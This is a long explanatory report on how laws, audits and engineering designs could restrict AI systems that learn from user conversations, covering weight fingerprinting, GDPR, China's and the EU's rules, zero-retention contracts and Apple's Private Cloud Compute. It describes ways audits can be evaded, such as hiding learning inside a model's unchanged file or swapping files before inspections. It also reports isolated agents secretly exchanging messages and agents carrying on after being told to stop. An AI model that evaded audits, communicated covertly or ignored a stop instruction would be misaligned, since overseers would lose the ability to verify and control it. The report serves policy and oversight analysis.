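A rule requiring a frozen model would forbid frequent updates and changes within a session, and an inspector can check it without seeing any customer's data. When testers approve a model, they use a cryptographic hash function to turn its file into a short string, called a fingerprint, which they record. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. The inspector later computes the fingerprint of the file in service and compares it with the recorded one. If they match, the file contains the same weights, and nobody has fine-tuned it since approval.

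The inspector has to be sure that the company uses this file. A dishonest operator could show the inspector the approved file and answer customers with another. It could also switch back to the approved version before each visit, since a company can replace a model quickly, as Cursor does. The remedy is to take the fingerprint each time a server loads the model, using hardware that signs a statement of what it is running.

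Even a genuine fingerprint match covers only the contents of the file, not stored memory. An adapter is normally in a separate file too, so the base file's fingerprint stays the same however often the company retrains the adapter. To detect an adapter, the inspector needs a list of every file the server loads, with a fingerprint for each. The company may also train the next model on the frozen model's logs and register the successor's fingerprint as it would for any new release. Fingerprints can't reveal what data went into the successor, so inspectors would have to use statistical tests of training data to investigate that.

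A mismatch shows that the stored weights changed, but not whether customer conversations caused the change. Converting the weights to another number format changes the fingerprint although the model has learned nothing, and so does a legitimate repair. The operator would have to explain the difference.

### Learning inside an unchanged file

*In-Cell Learning* (version of 1 September 2026) claims that a released model can keep learning while the tested file stays bit-for-bit identical, which would make the fingerprint problem worse.

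The method exploits the way developers compress models. To save space, they round each weight to one of 16 values, which takes 4 bits to store. The file holds a code for each weight and a scale for each block of weights, which turns the codes back into numbers. Suppose the permitted values around one weight are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Everything between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2, so a weight of 0.23 has the same code as a weight of 0.20. The paper calls that interval a cell and confines all learning to it:

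W = Ŵ + M ⊙ tanh(s · BA)

Ŵ contains the released values, and M contains the distance from each one to the nearer wall of its cell. B and A are two thin grids of the kind used in adapters, s is a fixed number, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so no weight can leave its cell, whatever the training data. Rounding the new weights with the original scales gives back the original codes.

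The new knowledge still has to be stored somewhere. For a model with 27 billion weights, the released file is 12.2 gigabytes and the update is a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes. Deleting the update file restores the tested model exactly. An inspector with a complete list of loaded files would see the update, but would miss it by checking only the main file.

The experiments show that this space can hold a useful amount of information. The method stored 83 to 99 per cent of 291 real facts in released versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models. The updated models also correctly answered 78 to 88 per cent of the rarely asked questions from a public benchmark that the original models had got wrong.

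The longest test on a model with 8 billion weights wrote six batches of made-up facts into the model one after another, in two runs. At the end, the model retained at least 92.8 per cent of what it had first learned from each earlier batch. After every write, a check of all 6.9 billion constrained weights found none outside its cell. But the model learned less from each new batch. In one run, its recall of newly written facts fell from 76 per cent for the first batch to 38 per cent for the last.

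The six batches were not all written into one unchanged file, because each update uses up some of the room in the cells. After every second batch, the researchers rounded the weights afresh and produced a new file, a step the paper calls consolidation. Each consolidation changed about a third of the codes, and anyone comparing fingerprints would have seen two new versions during the test. The researchers also had to keep replaying old material to the model. In a test on a smaller model, recall of the first batch fell to 19 per cent of its initial level after five later batches, but only to 85 per cent when they replayed samples of earlier material. An operator that had to delete interactions after training on them could not replay them.

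The evidence is uneven. Of the paper's 206 groups of experiments, 190 used only one random seed, and the paper lists eight claims from earlier drafts that its own data later contradicted. In every experiment, a person chose the material and started the update, although the subtitle refers to language models that "update their own weights". The material was all facts, so nobody yet knows whether the cells can hold new skills. The researchers also did not test the method on customer conversations.

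The paper's argument is a chain of eight steps. One is a proof that training cannot push a weight out of its cell, and six rest on measurements, such as how much the cells can hold and whether a consolidated model accepts new facts. The remaining step, that the cycle of writing and consolidating can go on without limit, remains open. In one sequence of nine consolidations, the scales grew to 1.33 times their original size and showed no sign of settling. The paper's results do not yet show whether the scales would eventually level off or keep growing until the model failed.

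The paper states explicitly that a model's behaviour can change even when its file does not. Over a full cycle, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, dropped by 13.7 points. The paper advises auditors to repeat their behavioural tests on the weights in use. It also notes that a fingerprint of the codes alone would not reveal a change to the scales, which would alter the whole model. A company could comply with a rule against changing "the model file" and still teach the model thousands of facts from customer conversations. A rule against changing the weights with which the model computes its answers would cover this case.

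### Updates within limits

Regulators could allow the weights to change but restrict how. They could require developers to test each new version before it goes into service, as Cursor does. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) proposed a stricter version for the US Navy, which wanted software to track aircraft on a ship's deck. The system keeps one set of weights in reserve while another learns from incoming images. The learned set replaces the reserve set only if it meets the safety and performance standards and, where the operator requires it, a person approves. In tests on rotated handwritten digits, retraining helped when the images changed slowly and made little difference when they changed fast. The system had no correct answers to compare its output with on live images, so it had to estimate its performance from indirect signs such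 as confidence. A phone company would have the same difficulty measuring its system's performance when a customer stops writing.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, try to make testing after each change unnecessary. They calculate in advance a region of weights within which the model is certain to meet a chosen standard, and then keep every update inside it. Let θ be the tested weights and φ a measure of error on one task, for which they use one minus accuracy. A region T that contains θ is safe at level δ if

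E[ φ(θ′, x, y) ] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T,

where the average runs over the inputs x and correct answers y of that task. With δ = 0.1, any model in the region must get at least 90 per cent of the task right.

In practice the region is a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. To find the worst result inside the box, the software passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If an input is 2 and a weight may lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the product lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and this range goes into the next layer. The software then searches for a large box whose worst case still meets the standard. During later training, the software keeps each weight within its limits. If the limits for a weight are 0.48 and 0.53 and a training update would raise it to 0.60, the software sets it to 0.53.

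The guarantee holds for any training method and any new data, even data written by an attacker. The objection in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* to tests of a model's answers doesn't apply here, because Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues examine the weights themselves and limit the update. They think this could be useful where regulators want evidence before a change, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for planned updates to some medical software.

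The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The original model must already meet the standard. The standard must be a bounded number that software can measure on examples, and those examples must be a random sample of the task as it will be in use. If customers start asking about different things, the guarantee still covers only the kinds of questions they asked before. The sample must also be large enough. At 95 per cent confidence, the paper's formula requires a safety margin of about 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.2 points with 10,000.

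The guarantee does not ensure that the model learns the new task. In one experiment, a network that had learned to recognise one pair of digits then had to learn a second pair. When it stayed inside a standard box, its accuracy on the new pair was only 20 per cent. This rose to 73 per cent when the researchers used a sample of the new digits to shape the box in advance. An operator can do this only if it knows roughly what the new task will be. Each further task adds another box, and the weights must stay where all the boxes overlap.

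Size is the main obstacle. The ranges become wider and less realistic with every layer, so the early layers of a deep network end up almost frozen. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on a small image network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer, and on the final layer of ResNet18, an older image model. That final layer has about 5,000 weights when there are ten possible answers. To classify hate speech and the sentiment of reviews, they trained only a single layer on text representations from commercial language models, which stayed frozen. Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The method can in principle apply to a model of any size, but nobody has shown that it would let a model as large as Composer 2.5 learn anything useful.

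A bound of this kind addresses the worry that an update will undo what testers approved. It does much less for privacy, because the standard is an average over many questions. A support agent could answer 95 per cent of them correctly, stay well within the bound, and still reveal the address the customer gave on Monday to anyone who asked for it by the customer's name. The company could add a standard for leaks, but it would need to know in advance which questions might cause one.

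## How the rules are written

Legislators did not have learning chatbots in mind when they wrote most of the existing restrictions. Most restrictions are based on something older and easier to define, such as the purpose for which a company holds data, a person's consent, the approved state of a product, or a contract. What a restriction is based on determines who has to obey it and whether it covers an agent's notes as well as its weights.

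### Purpose and storage limits

If the phone company operates in the European Union, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) governs what it may do with the address that Monday's customer supplied. Under Article 5(1)(b), companies must collect personal data for specified purposes and must not process it further in a way that is "incompatible with those purposes". Article 5(1)(e), which Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, reproduces in its *Data Protection Principles*, allows a company to keep data in identifiable form "for no longer than is necessary" for those purposes, with exceptions for archiving, research and statistics.

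Neither provision mentions AI, so neither depends on how a system learns. Storing a note, adding an entry to a search index and training a model all count as using personal data if they involve information about an identifiable person. Even a model's weights may fall under data protection law unless the developer can show that nobody can extract personal data from them, according to the European Union's *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a training course for engineers. A lesson that relates to no identifiable person, such as "check the address first", falls outside the Regulation.

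Much depends on what counts as "incompatible". Article 6(4) lists factors to weigh, including the link between the old and new purposes and the possible consequences for the person. Keeping a note about the SIM card fault in case the customer calls again is close to the purpose she had in mind. Training next year's model on her messages is much further from it, but the company could argue that improving its support was part of the purpose from the start.

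These duties bind the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Here that is normally the phone company, even if a supplier runs the model. The European Union's *The Deployment of an AI System*, a companion course on law, gives the example of a hospital that uses another company's diagnostic model. If a patient objects to training, the hospital must not train on her data and must make sure the developer does not either. If the developer trained the model on data from elsewhere, the hospital probably has no control over that training, and the patient has to take her objection to the developer.

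The controller also carries much of the burden of proof. Article 5(2), which Eduverse's *Principles relating to processing of personal data* reproduces, requires the controller to "be able to demonstrate compliance". A company with no record of what it did with a log can therefore be in breach even if nobody can prove that it trained on the log. The engineering course recommends recording what the company deleted, when, and who authorised the deletion, and keeping a version history so that engineers can trace what each automatic retraining changed. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

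### Consent to training

China has a rule specifically about training on conversations. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), which took effect on 15 July 2026. The central duty in Article 16 is that providers "must not use sensitive personal information in interaction data for model training" unless the user gives separate consent or another law allows it (translated by the law firm Latham & Watkins in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Separate consent means the user agrees to this use specifically, not just to the general terms of service.

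The draft went further than the final text and required consent for training on interaction data in general. The public could comment on it from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026, according to Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). Under the final text, a provider has to sort conversations before training. A single message to a companion app may include a user's account of her depression, which is sensitive, and her taste in films, which probably is not. An inspector who finds that message in a training set also has to decide which parts needed consent.

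Article 16 requires providers to let users copy and delete their chat history, but it does not restrict stored memory. The Measures apply only to services that imitate a human personality and offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They expressly exclude customer service and work assistants. The phone company could therefore train its agent on Monday's conversation without breaching the Measures, though China's general law on personal information would still apply.

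The best evidence of a breach would be a training set containing sensitive messages that the provider has no record of consent to use. Providers must keep network logs. They must also submit a safety assessment, which covers how they handle training data, before launch, after a major technical change, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Provincial authorities review these assessments every year, but the providers write them themselves.

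Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities first warn the provider and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can shut down the service and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000). A large company would fear the shutdown far more than the fine. China's Personal Information Protection Law allows much larger fines for serious breaches, up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

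In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's amended children's privacy rule, which most companies had to comply with by 22 April 2026, focuses on disclosure. A company that runs an online service for children under 13 must let parents agree to data collection without agreeing to disclosure to third parties, unless disclosure is "integral to the website or online service". When it published the amendments, the Commission said that disclosure for AI training is not integral. A toy maker that sends children's chats to an AI developer for training therefore needs a separate consent from the parents. A toy maker that trains its own model doesn't need this second consent, but it still needs parental consent to use the data and may not keep the data indefinitely. Investigators would look for the consent records and the written retention policy that the rule requires. Civil penalties can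 exceed $50,000 per violation.

### Limits on change after approval

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats learning as a change to a product. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. The Act permits these systems to keep learning, on conditions. Under Article 15(4), providers of systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into service" must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "biased outputs influencing input for future operations". For example, if a lending system rejects every applicant from one district, its later training data will not show which of them would have repaid, so the data cannot correct the mistake.

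Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. It exempts changes "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and described in the technical documentation. The lending system's supplier could declare in advance that it will retrain the model every month on repayment records and keep its accuracy within stated limits. The monthly versions would then need no new assessment. But if the supplier added applicants' chat messages to the training data without declaring this in advance, and the change affected the system's compliance, the supplier would have to repeat the assessment.

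The exemption is therefore only as strict as the provider's plan, and for most stand-alone high-risk systems the provider carries out the assessment itself. US regulators accept comparable change plans for medical software. An inspector would look for a breach by comparing the declared changes with the version history, the test results and the fingerprints of the deployed files. The Act regulates whole systems as well as models, so a growing memory store could arguably count as a modification even if the weights stay frozen. The maximum fine for a provider is generally €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

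Neither article applies yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, *The National Law Review* reported that month. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Even then, an ordinary customer-service agent is unlikely to count as high-risk.

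### Learning only before service

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before approval and do not change in service. The paper is guidance, so it does not make learning in service illegal, but a manufacturer seeking approval for a system that learns in flight would have no agreed method for showing that it is safe.

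The burden falls on the company that applies for approval. A software fingerprint can show whether the software in an aircraft differs from the approved version. The main sanction is the refusal or loss of approval, which could cost a manufacturer more than a fine. This approach protects the tested state of the product but does not protect privacy. The manufacturer may still record every flight, train a new version on the ground and submit that version for approval.

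### Contracts and opt-outs

Private contracts can cover the ordinary chatbots that product rules leave out. The phone company might get its supplier to promise not to train on customer conversations, or it might pay for zero data retention. Such a promise binds only the two companies, so Monday's customer usually cannot sue to enforce it. The phone company can inspect the supplier's training data only if the contract gives it a right to audit. If it proved a breach, it could end the contract and claim damages, but it would struggle to value one conversation in a very large training set.

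Consumers usually get a setting instead of a negotiated contract. In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic began asking consumers, but not business customers, whether it could train on their chats with its model Claude. It planned to keep the chats for up to five years if they agreed and for 30 days if they did not. Users who later changed their minds could stop future training, but their chats would remain part of models Anthropic had already trained. The best record of a breach would be a user's setting history alongside the date the company added the chat to a training set, and the company holds both.

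### When use changes the model

The AI Act and the aviation guidance both assume that somebody can identify and test a finished product. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), Georgetown University law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that this assumption may fail if models learn in use. He notes that parts of the AI Act and of California's SB 53 apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a rough measure of capability. If a model keeps gaining abilities after release, the computing power its developer used becomes a less reliable guide to what it can do. Each user could also end up with a different model.

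Audits done before release would become outdated in the same way. Wilf-Townsend asks what would happen if a pharmaceutical company's everyday work gradually made its model better at helping someone build a biological weapon. The audit would describe the model the developer shipped, not the company's dangerous version.

Wilf-Townsend's argument about liability uses an insurance example. A developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company then retrains the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's use of it over time unintentionally makes it discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but could hardly have foreseen it. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls the model, and the software company is somewhere in between. AI companies are currently the obvious parties to regulate because they understand their models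 best and control what the models can do. If models learn in use, the party that understands a model best might no longer control it. He also doubts rules that target a developer's internal policies and conduct, because the important changes might happen after the developer has done its part.

His argument is conditional, and he accepts that continual learning may never arrive or may turn out to be harmless. Existing commercial systems support only part of it. Cursor's frequent updates would quickly outdate an audit, but the company runs the whole cycle itself, so knowledge and control both stay with it. The liability problem he describes is more pressing when a client firm adapts the weights through its own use, and most pressing when individuals run and change models on their own computers.

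### Gains outside the model

Product rules can also fail while the weights stay the same. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues describe three ways a system can improve without further training of its base model. It can use more computing power to answer each question, someone can connect the model to better tools and instructions, or its user can have something the developer lacked, such as classified data. In one of their examples, researchers brought a small open model, Qwen3-4B, level with larger reasoning models by using more computing power per question. In another, Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown security flaw.

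Goemans and colleagues discuss continual learning separately, as a future development that typically involves changing a model's parameters. But stored memory, which is already in use, fits their description of improvements to the system around the model. Testing the frozen model alone would not have shown the gains that Tablan and colleagues measured from stored notes.

They want governments to keep rules for models and add others, including rules for companies that build products on those models. They argue that when a product is far more capable than its base model, its provider is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility. They acknowledge that regulators would struggle to pick out the providers of such products from the many companies that build on AI models. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if responsibility moved from developers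 to their customers. The paper also has no measure of how much recent progress came from outside the base model, and it calls for better measures.

They consider the objection that the base model still limits what any tools can achieve, since many of the impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They reply that more people can reach dangerous results as widely available models improve, even if the best results still require the best models. This reply is reasonable for cyberattacks but matters less for privacy, because even a weak model can repeat a customer's address from a note.

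### Rules that bind the operator

Both arguments are weaker against rules that bind the operator. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the phone company has to account for the customer's address whether the address is stored in a note, an adapter or the main weights, and nobody has to decide which version of the model is the finished product. In the insurance example, discrimination law can hold the insurer responsible for how it treats its clients, whatever changed inside the software. The AI Act partly addresses the arguments through Article 25, under which a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider.

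Operators can also obey a ban on reuse without much technical expertise. An insurer can ask whether a product has a memory, find out where the logs go, and refuse to buy a product that learns from its clients, even if it cannot predict how a thousand small updates will affect its software.

Operator rules also have gaps. The phone company could comply fully while its supplier trained on logs the company never saw. A person who runs an open model at home is also an operator, but regulators are unlikely to inspect that computer. A rule about personal data would not stop a model from learning dangerous chemistry in a laboratory, and the developer still has the most expertise on capabilities of that kind. Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might control how developers allow their models to change. This seems more practical than monitoring every user's copy, which he points out would itself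 threaten privacy.

### Drafting a prohibition

A legislator who wanted to restrict learning directly might begin with two sentences.

> The operator of an AI system must not allow the system to learn from its interactions with users. The operator must delete all data from an interaction when the interaction ends.

The wording seems strict, but it gives poor results in five common situations.

| Situation | Effect of the draft | Fault |
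|---|---|---|
| A chatbot saves a customer's choice of large print | The operator must delete the setting she asked for | Covers too much |
| An agent keeps a notes file about customers | The operator must delete "data from an interaction", but may argue that the agent's own notes are something else | Unclear |
| Several agents share a store of lessons, such as "check the address" | The operator may argue that a frozen model learns nothing and that the lesson is not customer data | Covers too little |
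| A supplier retrains a model on logs | The deployed system stays frozen while its successor learns, and the supplier is not the operator | Covers too little |
| A user pastes in an old conversation | The operator must stop the system from using it | Covers too much |

The word "learn" causes most of the problems because it could mean anything from remembering a font size to changing the model's weights. The deletion duty is a separate problem because it would destroy records that the company needs for billing disputes and inspectors need for investigations. It would also conflict with the AI Act, which will require operators of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. A better draft would describe the forbidden uses and leave storage to other rules.

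> An operator must not use a record of an interaction, or anything derived from it, to influence a later session or change any model's weights, and must not let a supplier do so. This rule does not prevent using settings that a user entered and can view and delete, text a user supplies in the current session, or general instructions that a named employee has tested and approved.

The customer keeps her large print, and users may paste in whatever they like. The agent can no longer consult its notes file, because notes are derived from interactions, so a customer who calls back on Friday has to explain her problem again. The agent can keep the shared lesson about addresses only if an employee tests it and adds it to the agent's instructions.

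The new draft forbids all retraining on logs, including the occasional retraining that produces a new model. A legislator concerned mainly with privacy might find this too strict and allow training with separate consent, as China does for sensitive information. One concerned mainly with safety testing might allow changes that the developer declared in advance, as the AI Act does.

Operators could still exploit the exceptions. A company could fill a customer's message box with her last conversation and claim that she supplied the text when she pressed "send". It could also have one employee approve 10,000 lessons in an afternoon. Legislators could close these gaps by requiring users to supply text on their own initiative and companies to keep the test results for every approved instruction.

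Neither draft helps a customer who suspects a breach but cannot see inside the system. A third sentence could borrow from Article 5(2) and require the operator to demonstrate compliance by producing a list of every store and file the system can read and a log of everything it retrieves. Because that log would itself record the customer's interactions, the operator would have to keep it where the system could not read it.

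## Services built to retain nothing

As long as a conversation is stored somewhere, inspectors have to check that the company follows any rule on reusing it. A company can avoid much of that inspection by running the service so that it keeps little or nothing. The weakest protection is a setting that the user can turn on or off. Contracts, separate storage and servers that cannot keep a request give progressively stronger protection.

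### Settings and contracts

With a user setting, the operator still receives the conversation and only promises to treat it differently. Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data* lists where a conversation may persist: in memory during processing, in temporary logs or caches, in records for debugging and abuse monitoring, and sometimes in longer-term storage. A setting that stops training may leave all of these unchanged.

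Some settings cover even less. The coding tool Claude Code, for example, sometimes asks users to share a transcript, and declining prevents only that upload. If a user agrees, Anthropic receives the conversation and the raw session log and keeps them for up to six months.

Providers sell businesses a stronger promise, zero data retention, by contract. It never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Monday's customer therefore benefits only if the phone company has arranged it.

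By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days for most of its developer services. For customers it has approved for zero retention, it leaves prompts and responses out of those logs and ignores any instruction to store a response. Anthropic makes a similar promise in *API and data retention* not to store prompts or responses after returning the answer. Both companies still keep some data, and their promises exclude several features.

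| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt cache | Encrypted, on the machine that ran the model, for up to 24 hours | In memory until the cache expires |
| Flagged content | Images that may show child sexual abuse, for manual review | Inputs and outputs, for up to 2 years |
| Uploaded files | Until deleted or expired | Until deleted or expired |
| Files in code-running containers | Until the container expires or the customer deletes it | Up to 30 days |
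| Batch jobs | Until deleted | 29 days |
| Hosted agent sessions | Until deleted | Until deleted |

A prompt cache only avoids reprocessing the same text, and does not carry one user's address into another user's conversation. The agent sessions matter much more because they hold history that an agent could reuse. OpenAI also excludes stored conversations, searchable document stores and fine-tuning jobs from zero retention. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which label conversations as possible misuse, even when it does not keep the conversations themselves.

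A customer can leave the zero-retention arrangement by accident. Anthropic does not block these customers from using excluded features, and treats using one as a choice to leave the arrangement for that data. If a programmer at the phone company lets the agent run code on Anthropic's servers, the data involved may stay there for 30 days, and she gets no error message. Anthropic's software does reject most requests that use an excluded feature when they come from organisations under its separate arrangement for health data. Anthropic could presumably enforce zero retention the same way.

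The contract also doesn't limit what the phone company keeps. Anthropic's memory tool qualifies for zero retention because the notes are stored on the customer's own computers. The phone company could have its agent write a note about every caller, store the notes in its own database and return them to the model the next day. The agent would then learn from every conversation without Anthropic breaking its promise.

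OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models after giving written notice. It may then keep their content in encrypted logs that its staff do not normally read. It may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it, if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

### The dispute over misuse monitoring

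On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required business customers to accept 30 days of retention to use Mythos 5, Fable 5 or later models of similar ability. The company argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, and a system that checks and discards each message separately may never detect the pattern.

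Several customers objected. According to Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns*, Palantir pressed for guarantees of zero retention that Anthropic could not revoke, and Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work. A security consultant in the article predicted that firms insisting on zero retention would have to use older models.

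The providers found a compromise. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing. The customer stores its own conversations, automated systems search them for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a similar design on 1 September, and Anthropic promised eligible customers ordinary zero retention on its Fable models until the new system was ready.

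According to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, an early version of the option was due on 23 November. Customers still have to keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but they can keep them in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the data for 15 minutes at a time. If it finds something, Anthropic and the customer both receive an alert, but only the customer can read the conversations that triggered it.

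*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the change more accurately than "zero data retention" does, since a month of conversations still exists. The design protects those conversations from the model's developer but places them with the phone company, whose agent has the most use for them. If that agent were barred from learning from past conversations, the company would have to block the agent's access to the records that the provider requires the company to keep.

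### A separate store for each customer

The phone company may need some memory so that customers who call back don't have to start again. It can keep each customer's records in a separate store with its own encryption key, and give the agent only the key for the customer it is serving. When the agent serves a different customer on Tuesday, it cannot open the records from Monday's call, however closely they match the new problem. If all customers shared one store behind a filter, a single mistake in the filter could expose everyone's records.

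Separate keys also simplify deletion. If the company destroys a customer's key, every backup encrypted with it becomes unreadable at once, although any summary the agent saved elsewhere survives. With separate keys, however, a fix the agent finds for one customer cannot help another. The agent can still learn about the same customer from one call to the next.

A design that separates agents may also fail in operation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages.

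### How Private Cloud Compute handles a request

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the fullest public design for a server that keeps nothing. Apple introduced it in 2024 for requests too demanding for the model on a phone. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's description of the system, explains that ordinary encryption is not enough because a server has to read a request to run a model on it, whereas a messaging service can pass on messages it cannot read.

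Suppose a woman asks her iPhone to summarise her emails with the phone company.

1. The iPhone assembles the prompt and the choice of model. It leaves her identity out of the routing information and attaches a single-use credential, which shows that the request is valid without showing who sent it.
2. Apple's load balancer, which spreads work across the data centre, offers a small group of servers. It doesn't know who is asking, so it cannot steer her to a server that an attacker controls.
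3. The iPhone checks each server's certificate, which confirms that the hardware has passed Apple's inspections. It also checks the server's attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which software is running, and rejects the server if that software is missing from a public log.
4. The iPhone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it. The request travels through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
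5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data.

The attestation depends on the same kind of fingerprint that an inspector can take of a weight file. The server's hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that nobody can copy out of the chip. The iPhone then compares the fingerprint with the public log. A match shows that a genuine server is running a listed version, but somebody still has to study the software to find out whether that version deletes anything.

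To keep data from leaving its servers, Apple removed general-purpose logging and the remote shell that engineers normally use to log in to a machine and fix it. Only measurements and log entries of types that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance can leave. Each server encrypts its storage with a random key that it replaces at every restart and never saves, so anything written there by mistake becomes unreadable after a restart. Apple protects the model files from changes in the same way it protects the software, so a conversation should not be able to alter the stored weights.

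Outside researchers can examine the software of every version in service and compare it with the log. Apple cannot remove an entry from the log without being detected. The company also supplies tools that simulate a server on a Mac. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, it provides source code for some parts as well, including the program that filters outgoing logs. Researchers who find a way to break the privacy guarantees can claim a reward.

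These checks are strong but not immediate. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after listing a version to publish the software itself, so an iPhone could trust a version for weeks before any outsider could study it. The log makes it more likely that someone will later discover a hidden recording function, but it cannot undo any copying that function has already done.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres on Nvidia and Intel hardware. For components that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent suppliers, so a flaw at one supplier should not be enough to defeat an iPhone's checks. Apple was still phasing in all the protections during that summer's preview.

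### What attestation leaves open

A program that the hardware identifies correctly may still contain a mistake or a deliberate back door. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) argues that attestation alone is therefore not enough evidence, unless users build and install all the software themselves on hardware they can review. Publishing the software helps if competent people examine it.

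Users also have to trust the hardware. These systems generally rely on confidential computing, in which a processor hides a running program's memory from whoever operates the machine. If the chip has a flaw, the operator might read the memory while the attestation still looks correct. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds network operators and abuse-monitoring systems to what users must trust. Apple says it does not rely solely on confidential computing when it uses Google's machines, partly because of attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

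Other companies run systems comparable to Apple's, but outsiders can check less of them. Google had an external auditor validate the design of its Private AI Compute for the first release, and promised deeper independent verification later. An auditor's report covers what the auditor saw at the time, whereas an iPhone checks the server before every request. Meta also has such a system, and Metz reports that OpenAI is testing one. *OpenPcc* (2026) proposes an open design for widely available hardware, which could let smaller companies offer the same protection. The security firm CENSUS tested confidential computing on rented graphics processors, and its *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* concludes that the surrounding tools and services need to improve before they can provide consistent, verifiable trust at scale.

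Apple's description also mentions only answering requests, and the security firm Trail of Bits took this as a sign that Apple was not using the servers for training. Its *PCC* (2024) points out that a system used for training would have to retain something from the data, since that is the purpose of training.

Finally, the server cannot control what happens to its answer after sending it. Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) shows developers how to use Private Cloud Compute in their own apps. If the phone company built its support app this way, Apple's server would retain nothing from the SIM card conversation. But the app could save the question and the answer, add them to a customer profile and send the profile with the next request. The attestation would still be correct every time. To enforce a learning restriction, an inspector would have to examine the app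 and the company's databases as well as the server.

### When does a task end?

A server can delete a summary as soon as it has sent it, but an agent often has to keep data while it waits. If a customer asks a phone company on Monday to move her number from another network, and that network releases it on Thursday, the company's agent has to store her request and a record of the forms it has sent until then. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude their hosted agent services from zero retention because such work needs saved data.

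The phone company can store this history itself and send it with every request, so that the provider's servers keep none of it. Anthropic's software can also shorten a long conversation without storing anything, by returning a summary to the customer's system.

Safety monitoring is another reason to keep a record while the task runs. OpenAI mentions the danger of an agent carrying on after a user tells it to stop. A monitor can detect this only if it has a record of both the instruction and the later action.

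A rule for agents therefore has to define the end of a task, as in this example.

> A task ends when the requested result is achieved, when the customer cancels, or 14 days after the customer's last message, whichever comes first. Within 24 hours, the operator must erase the agent's notes, working files and saved context, and must have every other agent or outside service that worked on the task do the same. The operator may keep a record of the transaction where no agent can read it.

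The time limit is for requests such as "keep an eye on my bill", which have no natural end and would otherwise justify keeping a history for years. Fourteen days would be too short for an insurance claim, so the limit has to depend on the task. The duty to involve other services is harder to enforce. Both providers warn that outside tools connected to their models have separate retention policies, so the phone company would need a matching contract with each supplier.

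If the customer calls on Friday because the number has stopped working, her call starts a new task with no history. A company that wants to avoid this could ask her on Thursday whether to keep the file open for another week.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

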